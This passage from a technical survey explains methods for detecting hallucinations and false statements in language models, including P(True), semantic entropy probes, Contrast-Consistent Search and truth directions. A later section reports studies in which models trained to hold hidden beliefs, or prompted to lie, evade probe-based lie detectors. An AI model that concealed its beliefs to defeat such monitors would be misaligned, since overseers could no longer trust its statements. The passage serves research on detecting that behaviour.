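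They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on trivia, arithmetic, filling in missing words, mathematics word problems and Python programming. With the largest model, answers that had a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them improved results further on the short-answer tasks, but helped less with code and mathematics word problems, where the answers are long. In the paper's example, the model judges whether "James Monroe" is correct as the third US president after seeing a list that includes Thomas Jefferson twice. This version uses some of the same information as semantic entropy, but the model, rather than a fixed formula, determines how disagreement among the answers affects the score.

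The solved examples in the prompt provide labels. Kadavath and colleagues got their best-calibrated results with 20 examples from the task being tested, each marked true or false. (Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 are correct.) Even their "zero-shot" prompt contained six handwritten solved examples. With that prompt, the largest model separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but nearly all its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. Adding more examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Labels therefore matter more for choosing a cut-off than for ranking answers, and a cut-off that works on trivia could let through almost every arithmetic error.

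The score also depends on how the model judges answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further on human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, though recalculating the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones, so a model's own answers may be particularly hard for it to judge.

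Later results for P(True) vary widely. In the *Nature* experiments, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve with model size. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) tested the original prompt on three sets of reasoning questions. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.73 with Qwen-2.5-7B, but only 0.39 to 0.51 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. At 0.39, the model tended to give its wrong answers a higher probability of being true than its right ones. P(True) is useful on a new task or model only if the model can judge answers to that task competently, and a cut-off carries over only if the model's general tendency to say "True" stays the same. IRIS, a more recent method, uses this kind of self-verification to train a probe.

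### Predicting whether the model knows the answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that it knows the answer, from the question alone. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and checked them against the answer key. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole system to predict the label.

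P(IK) is a supervised detector, and the logistic regression that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison is a simplified version of it. The 2022 results include an early test on unfamiliar tasks. The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

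| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia was better than chance on every task, but on three of the four new tasks it was far worse than on trivia. On arithmetic, its AUROC was higher than on trivia but so was its Brier score, which means that it ranked well but its probabilities were less accurate. On missing words, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and did much worse than a constant guess of 50%. Neither version was trained on the word problems, so the rise from 0.624 to 0.752 suggests that more varied training data helps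 a supervised predictor on tasks it hasn't seen.

P(IK) might have learned which questions are hard for any model rather than what its own model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models with different training data and looked at the questions that only one model got right. Each predictor gave the questions its own model got right a probability only about six percentage points higher than those the other model got right. The predictors had learned something specific to their own models, but general difficulty probably explains much of the score. P(IK) did respond to new information, rising from 18% to 78% on an obscure question about a state rodeo hall of fame when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

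If P(IK) relies on signs of difficulty, those signs must also indicate difficulty on the new task for it to work there. An obscure name may be a good sign that a trivia question is hard, but it doesn't indicate how hard a sum is.

### Stated confidence in newer models

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer, as a percentage. This needs only text, so it works with any chatbot, but the percentages tend to be high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested models from six companies in September 2026 on questions the models had to answer as agents.

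Of the 167 wrong answers in this 2026 audit, 72% had a stated confidence of 80% or higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was hard to find.

Good calibration isn't enough for detection. A model that is right 82% of the time and whose stated confidence is always 82% is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, stated confidence was barely better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.53 for both Llama models.

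Those models are small. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seem to do better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with the actual probability of being correct. The correlation averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but 0.48 for the other models. The other models also stated their confidence more coarsely, choosing a multiple of 5% about 91% of the time, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Coarse values produce many ties between answers, which limit how well a detector can rank them.

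Progress since then has been uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions and found that more reasoning effort and larger models generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so its "90%" means something different from GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found more overconfidence on some question sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, than on others, so the meaning of a stated confidence can also change with the subject.

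Training can make the percentages more useful. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained with rewards for justified confidence and penalties for overconfident errors became more likely to express uncertainty when it was wrong. The size of the effect varied by dataset. These rewards depend on knowing which answers are right, so the method needs labelled examples for training, even though the user only has to ask for a number.

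### Rebuilding the question from the answer

InterrogateLLM tests an answer by working backwards. If a model lists the wrong actors for a film, someone who sees only the list may guess a different film. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, turned this idea into a detector:

1. Give the model a few example questions with their answers, followed by the new question, and record its answer.
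2. Reverse the examples so that each answer comes before its question, and add the new answer at the end.
3. Have one or more models write the missing question five times, at gradually rising temperatures.
4. Convert the original question and the reconstructions into embeddings, and average their similarity.

If q is the embedding of the original question and q₁ to q_K are those of the K reconstructions, the score is

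similarity = (1/K) Σ cos(q, qₖ)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. The detector flags the answer if the average is below 0.91. Yehuda and colleagues chose this cut-off using pairs of similar and dissimilar questions from a separate dataset, so they didn't need answers marked right or wrong.

The InterrogateLLM paper tested the method on film casts, book authors and publication years, and capital cities. On answers about films from Llama-2-7B, an older open model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 when three models rebuilt the questions, compared with 0.82 for SelfCheckGPT. Much of the gain came from using several models. When Llama-2-7B rebuilt its own questions, the two methods were level on films, and InterrogateLLM was slightly worse on books, at 0.76 against 0.78. Just comparing the embeddings of the film question and the answer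 scored 0.77.

The film test also defined hallucination strictly, counting an answer as one if fewer than 80% of the names in the two cast lists combined appeared in both. An answer that correctly named seven of ten actors and invented nobody would count as a hallucination. This probably contributed to Llama-2-7B's 87% hallucination rate on films, and it means the detector was partly finding incomplete answers.

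Yehuda and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT's extra samples often repeated the original mistake, so the method classified the answer as true. Reconstructing the question from the answer can sometimes expose such an error, because the model has to make a different association. But in some cases a model reconstructed the right question from its own false answer. Using other models for the reconstruction reduced this problem.

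The method depends on each answer pointing to one question. A full cast list usually identifies a film, but "1998" could answer thousands of questions, so a correct answer may look false. A false answer may also look correct if a cast list contains one invented actor, because the other names still identify the film. Tasks with short answers, or answers that fit many questions, should therefore be difficult, although Deng and colleagues found that InterrogateLLM did slightly better than semantic entropy on their benchmarks, including one of mathematics problems.

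### Measuring how close the model was to another token

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other. Out-of-distribution detection methods are designed to recognise inputs like this that belong to none of the classes in the training data. Liu and colleagues apply the same methods to language models by treating each possible token as a class, so that writing an answer is a series of classifications, one for each token in the answer.

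At each step, the model produces a final hidden state z. Every token v in its vocabulary has a weight vector w_v and sometimes a constant b_v, and receives the raw score w_v·z + b_v. The token with the highest raw score, t, is the most probable. One of the two detectors that Liu and colleagues adapted, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token c overtook t:

distance = ((w_t − w_c)·z + b_t − b_c) / ‖w_t − w_c‖

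A small distance means that a slight change in the hidden state could have produced a different token. The distance is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores divided by how far apart their weight vectors are. The gap alone determines the odds between the tokens, so the geometric score contains information that the probabilities alone do not. For example, a gap of 2 always means odds of about 7.4 to 1, but the distance is 0.5 if the weight vectors are 4 units apart and 2 if they are 1 unit apart.

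The other detector, NCI, measures how closely the hidden state points towards the weight vector of the top token:

NCI = (z − μ)·w_t / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ is the average hidden state over the training data. Both detectors average their scores over all the tokens in an answer, and a low average indicates a higher risk of hallucination.

Liu and colleagues had to make several changes for language models. Usually only the company that trained a model can calculate μ, so they replaced it with the point where the raw scores of all the tokens are as nearly equal as possible. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has no constants b_v, that point is zero. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, NCI had an AUROC of 0.66 with this substitute and 0.63 with μ estimated from CSQA's own training questions.

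The size of the vocabulary was another problem. An image classifier may have a thousand classes, but a language model has over a hundred thousand tokens, most irrelevant at any given step. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the fDBD distance over only the most likely alternatives and divided it by ‖z − μ‖. Using the top 1,000 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary raised the AUROC on CSQA from 0.68 to 0.69. They tuned the number of alternatives on each dataset's training questions, so this version is lightly supervised. The version that uses every token doesn't need this tuning.

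Finally, a classifier always picks the class with the highest raw score, but sampling can pick a lower-scoring token. This difference had little effect: the AUROC of fDBD on CSQA stayed at 0.68 or 0.69 at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.

The table compares the versions without tuned settings on CSQA and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

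| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| NCI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
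| fDBD, all tokens | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The geometric detectors did best or nearly best in every column, and added less than one millisecond to the model's usual 32 per token. With the larger Qwen-3-32B, fDBD also beat perplexity on all three datasets. But some of the differences are small, and AQuA has only 254 questions. Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage because it had only three samples. Going from three samples to ten barely helped SelfCheckGPT on AQuA, though, so the bigger problem is probably that long chains of reasoning are hard to compare.

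Liu and colleagues describe their approach as robust to distribution shift, and the same formula did rank answers usefully on several datasets and models. But the results don't show that one cut-off would work everywhere, because AUROC compares answers only within each dataset. The distances also depend on the model's weight vectors, so a value from Llama can't be compared directly with one from Qwen. Even within one model, the average depends on the proportion of tokens that involve a real choice rather than routine words. Liu and colleagues say that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long and there is little to average.

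## Searching hidden states for truth without labels

P(True) fails when the model misjudges an answer, but the model's hidden states may still contain information about whether a statement is true. For example, a model trained to imitate people may repeat a popular misconception that its hidden states represent as false. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) tries to find this information without labelled answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, which is designed for questions with two possible answers.

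### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

CCS relies on a rule of logic: of a clear-cut statement and its negation, exactly one is true. It has four steps:

1. Write each question out twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and take the hidden state of the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" hidden state, and do the same for the "No" group. Rescale both groups.
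4. Train a linear probe that converts each hidden state into a probability that the text is true.

Without step 3, the probe could satisfy the rule just by detecting whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0. The table shows the loss for four possible outputs on the cat question.

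| Probe's output | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 |

The undecided probe is perfectly consistent, which is why the loss needs its second term. But the probes in the first and last rows have the same loss, even though one gets every question right and the other gets every question wrong. Something else therefore has to determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so CCS could never score below 50%. They also describe a way to determine the direction without labels, using statements joined by "and", but their main results use the answer key.

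### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The model's own preferred answer, adjusted for any general bias towards one option, was right 67.2% of the time. A supervised logistic regression on the same hidden states reached 83.7%.

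Most of the four-point gain came from one model, T5, whose accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. The other four models gained less than two points on average, and CCS did worse than RoBERTa's own answers. But CCS's accuracy depended less on the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

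Burns and colleagues expected CCS to work on any topic because the rule about negation applies to every topic, and they thought few other features of a hidden state would obey it. To test this, they trained a probe on each dataset and tried it on all the others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Its training examples used "Positive" and "Negative" as answers, but it also worked on questions with quite different answer words.

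Another of their results suggests a different explanation. They took the difference between the two hidden states in each pair, found the direction along which these differences varied most (the first principal component), and split the questions into two groups by their position along it. This method does not use the rule about negation, but its accuracy was 70.1%.

### Why other features satisfy the loss

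Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. The argument is short:

1. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal.
2. For questions that have the property, let the probe give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0. For the rest, let it do the reverse.
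3. In every pair, the probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0.
4. No probe can have a lower loss, so a perfect truth detector can at best tie with this animal detector.

Their second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. They take any probe and, wherever it disagrees with the chosen property, replace both probabilities in a pair, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss stays the same as long as its second term treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike, which the original version did not quite do.

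The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may not compute the animal property from the hidden states, and truth may be easier to find than that property. The researchers therefore added other features to the data to see which ones the probes detected.

The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Half the prompts had the word "Banana" added to the end, and the other half had "Shed". The label-free methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on the altered prompts. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not. Supervised logistic regression still worked well, so the hidden states still contained information about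 whether a review was positive or negative.

A real dataset is unlikely to contain anything so odd, so the second experiment added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The researchers point out that the probes could have been detecting only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, so this result doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of her beliefs. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get the same effect.

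The third experiment is closer to a real deployment. The prompt said that Alice, who classified short texts by topic, always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave her wrong answers on new texts about companies but did well on other topics. The simpler clustering methods mostly gave the right topic, and the instruction-trained T5 was accurate throughout.

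Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think the features that cause trouble will often represent other people's beliefs. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people think, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic would remove the "Banana" feature but not the features for these beliefs.

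### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that simple negations could make both CCS and a supervised probe called SAPLMA fail. SAPLMA is a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell trained on a language model's hidden states for statements labelled true or false, on topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA 30b, trained it on all topics but one, and tested it on the remaining one. Then they negated the test sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers.

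| Test topic | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after training on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would be right about half the time. Five of the six probes trained without negations did worse than that. The probes in the last column were also trained on the unnegated version of every test sentence, but this helped only a little.

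Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. The loss was very low, at 0.003 to 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which step 3 was supposed to prevent. These figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, whereas Burns and colleagues mainly used linear probes. Subtracting averages and rescaling leaves other differences between the two groups, which a nonlinear probe can exploit more easily. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results for the other versions they tried.

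They also argue that labels don't solve the problem. People can only label sentences whose truth they agree on, so a supervised probe might learn "true and easy to verify online" or "commonly believed" and still score well on every available test. CCS can also train on sentences that people can't label, but "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability just as well as "true" does. Both kinds of probe may therefore fail on a new domain, because a supervised probe may have learned something else that matched its labels and a label-free probe may have picked up a feature more prominent than truth.

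### Better normalisation

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove the planted features before training the probe. The effect of "Banana" may not cancel out when the probe compares the two texts of a pair, even though the word appears in both. This is because a model can also represent combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana", which differ within a pair.

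Their solution is to average the two hidden states in each pair, group similar averages into clusters, and run step 3 separately within each cluster. The averages contain little information about which answer is true, because each pair has one true text and one false text. The clusters should therefore reflect features such as the added word.

The table gives accuracy for Mistral-7B, an open model, on film reviews with the planted features.

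| Method | Random words, standard | Random words, clustered | Alice's opinion, standard | Alice's opinion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| First principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Supervised logistic regression | 94% | not applicable | 85% | not applicable |

Clustering recovers much of the accuracy CCS had lost, but the probe's accuracy still depends on the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% of the time when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". Clustering changed neither figure by more than a percentage point. Supervised logistic regression was right 81% of the time with both prompts.

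Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion generally distracted the probes less than in the earlier work. When they repeated the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice on three models, CCS was accurate with or without clustering. The proof still holds, but how often CCS fails seems to depend heavily on the model.

### Truth directions

Another reply is that models do represent truth consistently, even if CCS sometimes fails to find it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence that sufficiently large models have a truth direction for simple factual statements, which is a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate.

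Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negated sentences by finding two directions instead of one. The first separates true from false in all statements. The second also separates them, but it reverses when the sentence contains a negation. In simplified form, a probe's score for a statement is

score = t(a + bs)

where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, s is 1 for ordinary sentences and −1 for negated ones, and a and b measure how much the probe relies on each direction. If a is 1 and b is 2, a true ordinary sentence scores 3 and a true negated one scores −1, so the probe gets every negated sentence wrong. Training on both kinds of sentence lets the probe rely on the first direction alone. Their classifier, which learned from labelled statements, was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

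More recent tests suggest that the result depends on the layer and the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained supervised probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, but recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction accounted for more after that. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing.

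This doesn't fully explain the results from LLaMA 30b, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the model's last layers, where the newer work finds the fewest problems. The model itself may matter more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed this explanation and compared models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found that probes transferred well to simple logical changes such as negation but less well to harder question sets such as TriviaQA.

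The layer where probes work best also varies with the type of statement. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes trained on ordinary and negated sentences also worked on statements with "and" or "or" and on general facts, but accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B peaked two layers later than on the simpler sentences. In tests by Poulis and colleagues, probes could read the truth of arithmetic statements only from later layers, and they transferred much less well when checking a statement took several steps. Asking the model to assess whether the statement was correct helped probes transfer to factual tasks.

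All of these truth directions came from labelled statements. They are good evidence that hidden states contain information about whether a statement is true, at least for simple facts, but they don't show that a method can find that information without labels.

### Using truth probes on a model's own answers

Most of these experiments used statements written by people or built from templates. To check a generated answer with CCS, one can show the model the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and add "True" to one copy and "False" to the other. The results so far are poor. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) tested CCS with Llama-3.1-8B and found that it averaged 63% accuracy on a collection of mostly simple true and false statements and 57% on each of two sets of text written by models.

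CCS is likely to have difficulty when the model doesn't know the answer. Burns and colleagues say that the method requires a model that can evaluate the truth of the text and actually does so. If a model invents a date because it has no information about the event, its hidden states may contain nothing that marks the date as false. The loss still pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so, as Levinstein and Herrmann note, the probe's probabilities don't measure how sure the model is. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use a probe with more than two classes, so it doesn't have to classify every statement as true or false.

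The base rate of correct answers causes another problem. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each of the two answers was correct half the time. If a model gets 93% of its attempted answers right, as Gemini 4 Carbon roughly does on AA-Omniscience, then "True" is the correct ending 93% of the time. Subtracting the group averages then removes most of the truth signal, because most of the pairs share it. If the signal is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, its variance is 4 × 0.93 × 0.07, or 0.26, compared with 1 in a balanced set, so other features are more likely to be the most prominent. Clustering could make this worse, because a cluster containing only correct answers would lose its truth signal entirely.

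A model may also write from a character's point of view, which worried Farquhar, Varma and colleagues most. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially at telling right answers from wrong ones from the same character.

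*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with an accuracy of 82% when true and false statements counted equally, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. A lying model has the right answer available, unlike one that confabulates, so lies should be easier for a truth probe to detect. These failures are therefore a bad sign for using truth probes on hallucinations.

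Anyone using such a probe on a new kind of answer therefore needs to check what it has learned. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, recommend testing it on negations and on logically equivalent sentences, such as "not both A and B" and "either not A or not B". But a probe can pass these tests by tracking a character's beliefs, so the check also needs some answers marked right or wrong. A few dozen might reveal a badly wrong probe. With several hundred, it may be better to train a supervised probe, since supervised probes beat CCS by more than 12 points on the datasets Burns and colleagues used.

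## Training probes on labels the model produces itself

A probe needs a label for each training example, but the label doesn't have to record whether an answer was right. Several detectors use pseudo-labels instead, which come from the model or from an automatic rule. They share a recipe:

1. Collect questions or passages without marked answers.
2. Have the model respond, and save a hidden state from each response.
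3. Give each response a pseudo-label, such as "the model's answers to this question vary a lot".
4. Train a small probe to predict the pseudo-label from the hidden state.

Making the pseudo-labels can take a lot of computation, but only during training. Afterwards, the probe uses a hidden state that the model has computed anyway, so checking an answer adds almost no computation.

A probe can be more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learned from, because random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over many examples. The probe does learn consistent errors, such as popular myths labelled as true. Every pseudo-label measures something other than truth, so the probe works only on data where that measure is correlated with truth.

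Some methods label their training data automatically, without human annotators, but still use outside information about what is true, so their probes are supervised. The labelling system in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) uses the reference answers to its questions. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) uses a language model to mark hallucinated text with the help of reference evidence.

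*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that a simple probe, regularised logistic regression, makes much of the complexity of recent probes unnecessary. Its experiments used paired examples instead of open-ended questions, so the result may not apply to every method below.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute because the model must write about ten answers to every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict it from a single answer. For each training question, the model writes a main answer by always choosing the most probable token, and the researchers save a hidden state. The model then writes ten more answers at temperature 1, and the researchers use these to compute discrete semantic entropy.

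The training data had 2,000 examples with short answers and 1,000 with full-sentence answers. To label the short-answer examples, the model had to generate 20,000 extra answers, ten for each example. Ordinary semantic entropy would need the same number to check 2,000 questions, so the probe requires fewer generated answers overall once it has checked more than 2,000.

The probe is a logistic regression with two classes, high and low entropy, so the researchers need a cut-off γ between them. They choose the value that makes the entropies within each class as similar as possible, which means minimising

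Σ_low (H − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (H − H̄_high)²

where H is the entropy for one question and H̄ is the average for its class.

If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30, a cut between 0.90 and 1.61 gives a total squared error of 0.65, and the next best cut gives 1.03. The question at 0.90 therefore counts as low, even though its ten answers might fall into groups of six, three and one. If the five entropies were 0, 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.90, the best cut would be between 0.33 and 0.90, and the same question would count as high. Whether an entropy counts as high therefore depends on the other questions in the training set. Cutting at the median gave similar results in the paper's tests, but the median also depends on the data.

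Kossen and colleagues tried reading the hidden state at the last token of the answer and at the last token of the prompt. Reading it at the end of the prompt would let a system decline a question before generating any of the answer.

They tested five models on four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD without its passages, BioASQ and NQ Open, which consists of real Google queries. Probes applied at the end of short answers distinguished the high and low classes with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes applied before the answer scored slightly lower. Later layers worked best for short answers. For full-sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle, probably because the last layers mainly help predict the next word.

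Those figures measure how well the probes predict entropy. The entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as accuracy probes did when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probes. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy probes did better at most layers on every dataset except NQ Open. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples did better than either kind of probe.

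Matching a supervised probe without correctness labels is a good result, although labels may have influenced the choice of layers. For these comparisons, Kossen and colleagues combined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, which they chose by AUROC on the same dataset. They don't specify whether this AUROC was for predicting entropy or for finding wrong answers, which would require correctness labels. Their larger claim is that entropy probes do better than accuracy probes on new datasets.

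### Uncertainty or the type of question?

A probe could predict entropy well without detecting uncertainty if it relied on some feature of the questions that correlated with high entropy. To test this, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, even though its training data contained no passages.

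This is reasonable evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty, but it has weaknesses. The starting accuracy is surprisingly low, since the same model gets 64.8% of TriviaQA questions right elsewhere in the paper. A fall from such high entropy is also easier to detect than a typical difference between two questions. Finally, the passage makes the prompt much longer, and the extra length alone might affect the probe. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would have tested that.

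On BioASQ, the probes for Llama-2-7B predicted entropy very well even from early layers, where the model has done little processing. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ, unlike the other three datasets, has many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few different answers, so their entropy is usually low, and a probe could score well just by recognising these questions.

The pseudo-label partly measures how many answers a question allows, so entropy can be low when answers are wrong and high when they are correct. If a model answers yes-or-no questions at random, half its answers are wrong, but its entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, because there are only two possible meanings. Ten different correct answers to an open question would give 2.30. A probe that had learned to recognise yes-or-no questions would rate every answer about equally safe on a dataset made up entirely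 of them.

The probe also inherits semantic entropy's blindness to repeated mistakes, because the training data presents their hidden states as examples of low-risk answers.

### Matching names in Wikipedia

MIND, introduced in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), makes its labels from Wikipedia articles. It cuts an article off just before a randomly chosen named entity, such as a person or place, that appears after the first sentence. The model continues the article, and MIND keeps only the model's first sentence. It labels that sentence safe if it starts with the name in the original article, and a hallucination if the name appears nowhere in it. A sentence that mentions the name later fits neither rule.

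The probe is a small neural network that reads the last token's hidden state at the last layer. It was trained on 5,000 examples and predicted the pseudo-labels of 5,000 new ones with 71% accuracy, with all examples coming from the chat version of Llama-2-13B. Accuracy stopped improving at about 4,000 training examples.

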